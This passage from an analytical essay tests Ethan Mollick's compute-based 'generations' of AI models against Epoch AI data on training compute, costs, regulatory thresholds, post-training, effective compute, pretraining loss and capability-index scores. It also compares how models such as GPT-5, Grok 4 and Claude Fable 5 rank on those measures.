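GPT-5 was probably not Gen3, but Epoch AI thinks that GPT-4.5 was likely an attempt to build a model called GPT-5. If so, Mollick was right that OpenAI was preparing a Gen3 model and wrong only about which model would be called GPT-5. That is a reasonable error for an outside forecaster, though it would have misled readers who waited for GPT-5 expecting a much larger model.

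The leading companies did not move up together as they had with Gen2, although Mollick had also given the impression that they would. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fivefold a year. The largest models weren't always the best, and for much of 2025 the best available model was often still a Gen2 model.

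Mollick expected Gen4 "in a couple of years", which means around the autumn of 2026. Nobody outside the companies can say whether he was right. Mythos reached the Gen4 boundary several months early if Greenblatt's first guess was correct, but had only half the required compute if the revised guess is correct. Forecasting AI Futures says that 10^27 FLOP is roughly what the long-term trend would predict. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 3 gives about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by April 2026, so a Gen4 model should have existed by then if the trend for the largest runs held.

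Mollick forecast in One Useful Thing that a Gen3 model would cost a billion dollars or more, which was too high for the models that can be checked. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which comes to $490 million at rental prices. A separate calculation, based on the depreciation of purchased chips plus the cost of electricity, gives the same total. Both calculations use the same count of chip-hours, which depends on vague public statements by xAI, so their agreement is little evidence that the count is right.

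At the $2 rental price, a billion dollars buys about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, so Mollick's figure fits the upper part of Gen3. A model that barely qualifies as Gen3 would cost less than a fifth as much.

Mollick was closer on how fast costs would rise. He expected them to grow about tenfold with each generation, and Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive training run grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, adjusted for inflation. Grok 4, though, used about 24 times GPT-4's compute. Compute has become cheaper, so a tenfold increase in compute now raises costs less than tenfold.

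Mollick's billion-dollar figure for Gen3 models seems more plausible if it covers the research behind a model as well as the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which final training runs took 9.6%, or about $480 million. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, also spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. Mollick wrote of the cost "to train" a model, which normally means the final run, but a company building a Gen3 model would have to pay for the experiments too.

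### How many models will pass 10^26

The Gen3 label will become less useful for distinguishing models if Gen3 models become common. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many there will be. The researchers first estimated the largest training run in each future year from spending on chips, performance per dollar and the length of the run. They then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum roughly as in past years, and counted the models above each threshold.

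| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median: current trends continue | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

The projection covers only notable models, such as those that are highly cited, widely used or especially expensive. It counts each large training run once, however many products a company makes from it. For example, DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 count as one because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. Mollick applied his labels to products, so a count of Gen3 products would be higher than the projection's count.

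The median projection was that ten models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026. Published estimates identify far fewer, chiefly Grok 3 and Grok 4, and probably GPT-4.5. The projection could still be right, because the companies most likely to have trained models above that threshold have stopped disclosing their training compute.

Some AI laws use the same compute thresholds as Mollick's generations. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, the bottom of Gen2, to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models at or above that level, and another 22 it couldn't rule out. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26, the bottom of Gen3. Lawmakers have to define what counts as training, which Mollick could leave vague. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The EU also counts the computation spent on generating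 synthetic training data, so a small model trained on text from a larger one could exceed the threshold even if its own training run didn't. Epoch AI points out that as more models pass any fixed threshold, regulators will have to either oversee a great many models or raise the threshold.

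## Capability gains that the labels do not record

OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 came out three months apart in 2025 and have almost the same score on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Grok 4 used at least eight times as much training compute, so Mollick's scale puts them in different generations. A company can make a model more capable with little change to the total training compute that determines its label. It can change what happens after pretraining, let the model compute for longer before it answers, or use each FLOP more efficiently.

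### The second scaling law

In One Useful Thing, Mollick reproduced two graphs from OpenAI and wrote that they "may be the two most important graphs in AI". Both show scores on the AIME mathematics competition rising with compute. He took the left graph to show the training scaling law, that larger models are more capable. The right graph shows what he called the second scaling law, that a model gets better results if it spends more compute working through a problem before it answers.

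Mollick seems to have misread the left panel. It appears to follow a single model, o1, as OpenAI gave it more reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If so, the panel doesn't show the effect of model size, and the figure is evidence for two ways of improving a model without making it bigger. The case for larger models doesn't depend on this panel, since the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 are based on separate experiments.

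The right panel shows inference compute, which Mollick's definitions leave out. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10^14 FLOP to write a 500-token answer, and 4 × 10^15 if it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning. The longer answer uses forty times as much compute, but the model would have to write 25 billion such answers to match the smallest Gen3 training run. Grok 3 has the same label however many attempts it gets at each problem, but its AIME scores with one attempt and with 64 differed by 16 points.

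However, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 outperformed o3 while writing 50% to 80% fewer tokens, so the length of a model's reasoning is no better a guide to its ability than its training compute is.

Mollick argued that Gen3 models would have two advantages, greater training scale and the ability to reason at length. But he also wrote that reasoning makes even small models smarter, so the second advantage is not exclusive to Gen3. Claude 3.7, a Gen2 model that can reason at length, scores slightly above Grok 3 on Epoch AI's index.

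### How GPT-5 got by with less

Mollick's total includes post-training, but post-training used to be too small to affect it much. Epoch AI estimates that most language models once used a hundred times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. At that ratio, tripling post-training adds 2% to the total, while tripling pretraining nearly triples it. Epoch AI judges that, with the methods researchers developed for reasoning models around September 2024, tripling post-training improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining.

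Epoch AI's main explanation for GPT-5's smaller training run is that new post-training methods reduce the pretraining needed to reach a given performance. It illustrates the saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, the new methods could match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough figure based on limited data, and it varies with the test.

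OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning requires the model to work through many practice problems, which is slower and more expensive with a large model, and good problems take time to design. OpenAI was also short of time. Anthropic's models were consistently ahead in coding, and some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. The final training run was cheaper, but developing the model probably wasn't, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute nearly doubled in 2025, to about $9 billion.

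Post-training could deliver large gains with little added compute only for a limited time. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and every further increase would noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would reverse the decline in training compute, with a training run far larger than GPT-5's and probably larger than GPT-4.5's.

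### A faster rise on the capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table lists some models' scores and the generation each model belongs to by estimated training compute.

| Model | Released | Generation by compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Gen2 | 126.2 |
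| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | probably Gen3 | 137.6 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Gen3 | 139.1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Gen2 | 141.8 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Gen3 | 146.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gen2 | 147.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | Gen1, just | 149.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | probably Gen2 | 150.0 |

Each score is uncertain by a few points, so o3 and Grok 4 are effectively tied. Even so, the labels are a poor guide to how the models rank. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored at least as well as Grok 4 with about a fiftieth of the compute, and GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with perhaps a third of the compute.

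Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the non-reasoning models that led the index when they came out, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the leading reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The best score rose by 6 points a year along the first line and 14 along the second. The reasoning line also started nearly 5 points above the other in September 2024, which is about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

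Reasoning methods may not account for all of the gains. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found the same kind of break in three of four measures, but cautioned that several changes arrived within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning and more inference compute. Training runs also grew during the reasoning era, and the compute used to train most of the era's latest leading models is unknown.

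The timing of speed-ups at individual companies suggests that methods were a cause. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, split the index by company and found that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not show a similar speed-up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. This may be because Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

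### Effective compute

Developers also learn to get the same result from less pretraining, through cleaner data, better model designs and better training settings. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast this happens. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Another team estimated about three times a year, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed four.

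Effective compute takes account of these gains. It is the number of FLOP that an older method would have needed for the same result:

effective compute = actual training compute × gain in efficiency since a chosen date

GPT-5 came out 2.4 years after GPT-4. If efficiency triples every year, the gain over that time is 3^2.4, or about 14. Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 is then equivalent to about 9 × 10^26 FLOP with GPT-4's methods, near the top of Gen3. At Amodei's rate of four times a year, it is equivalent to 1.8 × 10^27, which would be Gen4. So GPT-5 is Gen2 by Mollick's raw FLOP count, which doesn't depend on an estimate of efficiency gains, and Gen3 or Gen4 after adjusting for them.

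At a threefold gain in training efficiency per year, better methods alone add the equivalent of one of Mollick's generations, a tenfold increase in compute, about every 25 months. If the compute used in the largest runs also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and a tenfold increase takes ten months instead of the seventeen it would take from compute growth alone.

The rate of three times a year is less solid than the agreement among the estimates suggests. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If those gains multiply, they come to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year. Small experiments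 may miss part of the gain, though. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements that do little in small training runs do much more in large ones. A single efficiency factor therefore can't be right for both a phone-sized model and a Gen3 model.

Some gains are far above the average. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, describes a model that matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the FLOP. Training it took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, no more than BloombergGPT used, and cost roughly half a million dollars.

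### Small models and their teachers

Distillation is another way to get a capable model from a small training run. A large teacher model produces text or probabilities that a smaller model learns to imitate. In February 2025, Mollick described the resulting models as smaller, faster, cheaper, and "still quite smart". His labels don't count the compute used to train the teacher. If xAI spent 10^24 FLOP distilling Grok 3 into a small model, the small model would be Gen1, although it could not exist without a Gen3 training run. Epoch AI raises the same accounting question about synthetic data but does not answer it.

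By October 2026, according to Mollick, in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), 180 models were better than GPT-4 had been at its release, and nineteen of them could run on a modern smartphone. A phone has room for only a few billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B is a model of about the right size, with 4 billion parameters and about 36 trillion tokens of pretraining text:

6 × 4 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP

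That is a twelfth of the compute Gen2 requires and about a twenty-fourth of GPT-4's. Alibaba would have needed to train a model of this size on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach Gen2. Even a phone model with 10 billion parameters would need about 170 trillion, so it is safe to assume that all nineteen are Gen1, one label below the model they surpass.

Slightly larger models have also overtaken Gen3. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, so it is almost certainly Gen1 too. It scores 145 on the Epoch index, 6 points above Grok 3, which was released 14 months earlier.

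### The pretraining record of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that complicate a possible conclusion from this, that pretraining had stopped mattering. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers use log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, as a shared measure of progress. He released the losses of 13 of the company's base models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

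According to overfeed.news, in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability that these models gave the correct next token was 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

Most of the improvement in pretraining loss since GPT-4 came after February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. At the old rate, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

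The long flat stretch shows how much OpenAI achieved by other means. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in loss. They are 27 points apart on the Epoch index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. He attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

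Part of the flatness may come from how OpenAI measured loss. The company changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, and a better model can have the same loss per token. OpenAI also acknowledges that its code sample was small.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress is not reflected in pretraining loss. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, the Epoch index rose 52% as fast at a fixed loss as it did for the best of those models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. So about half the progress came from outside pretraining. The other half came through lower loss, but extra FLOP accounts for only part of it, because better data and methods also lower the loss. Ivanov warns that the result may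 not apply to the leading companies' closed models.

Loss can also overstate progress. The 2026 break in OpenAI's losses does not appear in the capability indexes. In December, METR researchers hypothesized that this is because models differ in how well they use large numbers of output tokens (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Loss measures one prediction at a time, while a long task depends on how well thousands of tokens fit together. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's losses the same month. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not account for reinforcement learning.

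### The return of larger training runs

Defenders of scale can reasonably argue that the period of limited compute use was a temporary departure from scaling. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained a series of larger models with the compute it had built up. On this account, the steep fall in loss in 2026 came partly from larger runs that had been delayed. This is plausible, but gw presents it as a hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, not as established fact.

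It would also confirm Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6. The loss fell a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A much larger training run could explain the drop, but so could better data and methods, and OpenAI's chart doesn't give training compute. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) wished for the same plot with FLOP on the x-axis. Without compute figures, nobody outside OpenAI can use the chart to assign GPT-6 to a generation.

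Raschka also explains that post-training can't simply replace pretraining, because post-training lets a model access knowledge it gained in pretraining. Distillation needs a strong teacher model, and some efficiency gains appear only in large training runs. A company that stopped building large models would eventually have less to distil and refine.

The usual example is Anthropic's Mythos, which outside estimates put in Gen3 or at the edge of Gen4. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, treats Mythos as having succeeded Opus as Anthropic's largest model family and expects that it brought a substantial jump in capability. Mollick had early access to Claude Fable 5, the first public model of this class, and in *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (2026) he called it "a very real leap" over every model he had used. It could work for up to a dozen hours on specifications several pages long.

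On the Epoch index, Fable 5 scored 162.5, almost 5 points above Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released less than two weeks before. That gap equals about four months of progress at the reasoning-era rate. But Fable 5 was only slightly above Epoch AI's industry trend line, which is at 162.0 for that day, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which had scored 161.7 in April. Six weeks after Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6. Fable 5, the larger model, put Anthropic ahead for a time but continued the existing trend rather than starting a steeper one. Scale may well be necessary to sustain that trend, but that would not make it a good way to rank individual models.

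### What Mollick charts now

Mollick's more recent charts measure what models can do and what it costs. In a March 2026 essay, Mollick traced progress without generation labels, using four difficult tests and METR's graph of the longest tasks that models can complete. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In Mollick's October charts, this length rises from four minutes in 2024 to 17 hours in April 2026, which is eight doublings.

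METR's original set of tasks then became too easy to measure the best models. Mollick mentioned other studies suggesting that these models could do 17 weeks of work or more. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast and had become harder to measure. Task length is closer than FLOP to what an employer wants to know, but it depends heavily on which tasks the testers choose.

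He also charts the price of one correct answer on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The price fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, a factor of 750. In February 2025 he had charted the price per million tokens, which suits reasoning models less well because they may write thousands of tokens to reach one answer. The price of a correct answer reflects those extra tokens, as well as cheaper chips and more efficient models, and anyone with access to a model can check it without guessing how the company trained the model.

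Mollick uses the phrase "Jagged AGI" for overall ability. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that can be done on a computer. He judged that Claude Fable 5.2 almost met this definition. From a single prompt, it worked out how to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console and wrote six games for it. It also wrote a business plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students, but he stopped the experiment before finding out whether it could run a business.

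When Mollick asked the model to recreate a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Later, the model explained the rhythm of poems without considering what Auden had written about them. The model fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had not detected any of them itself.
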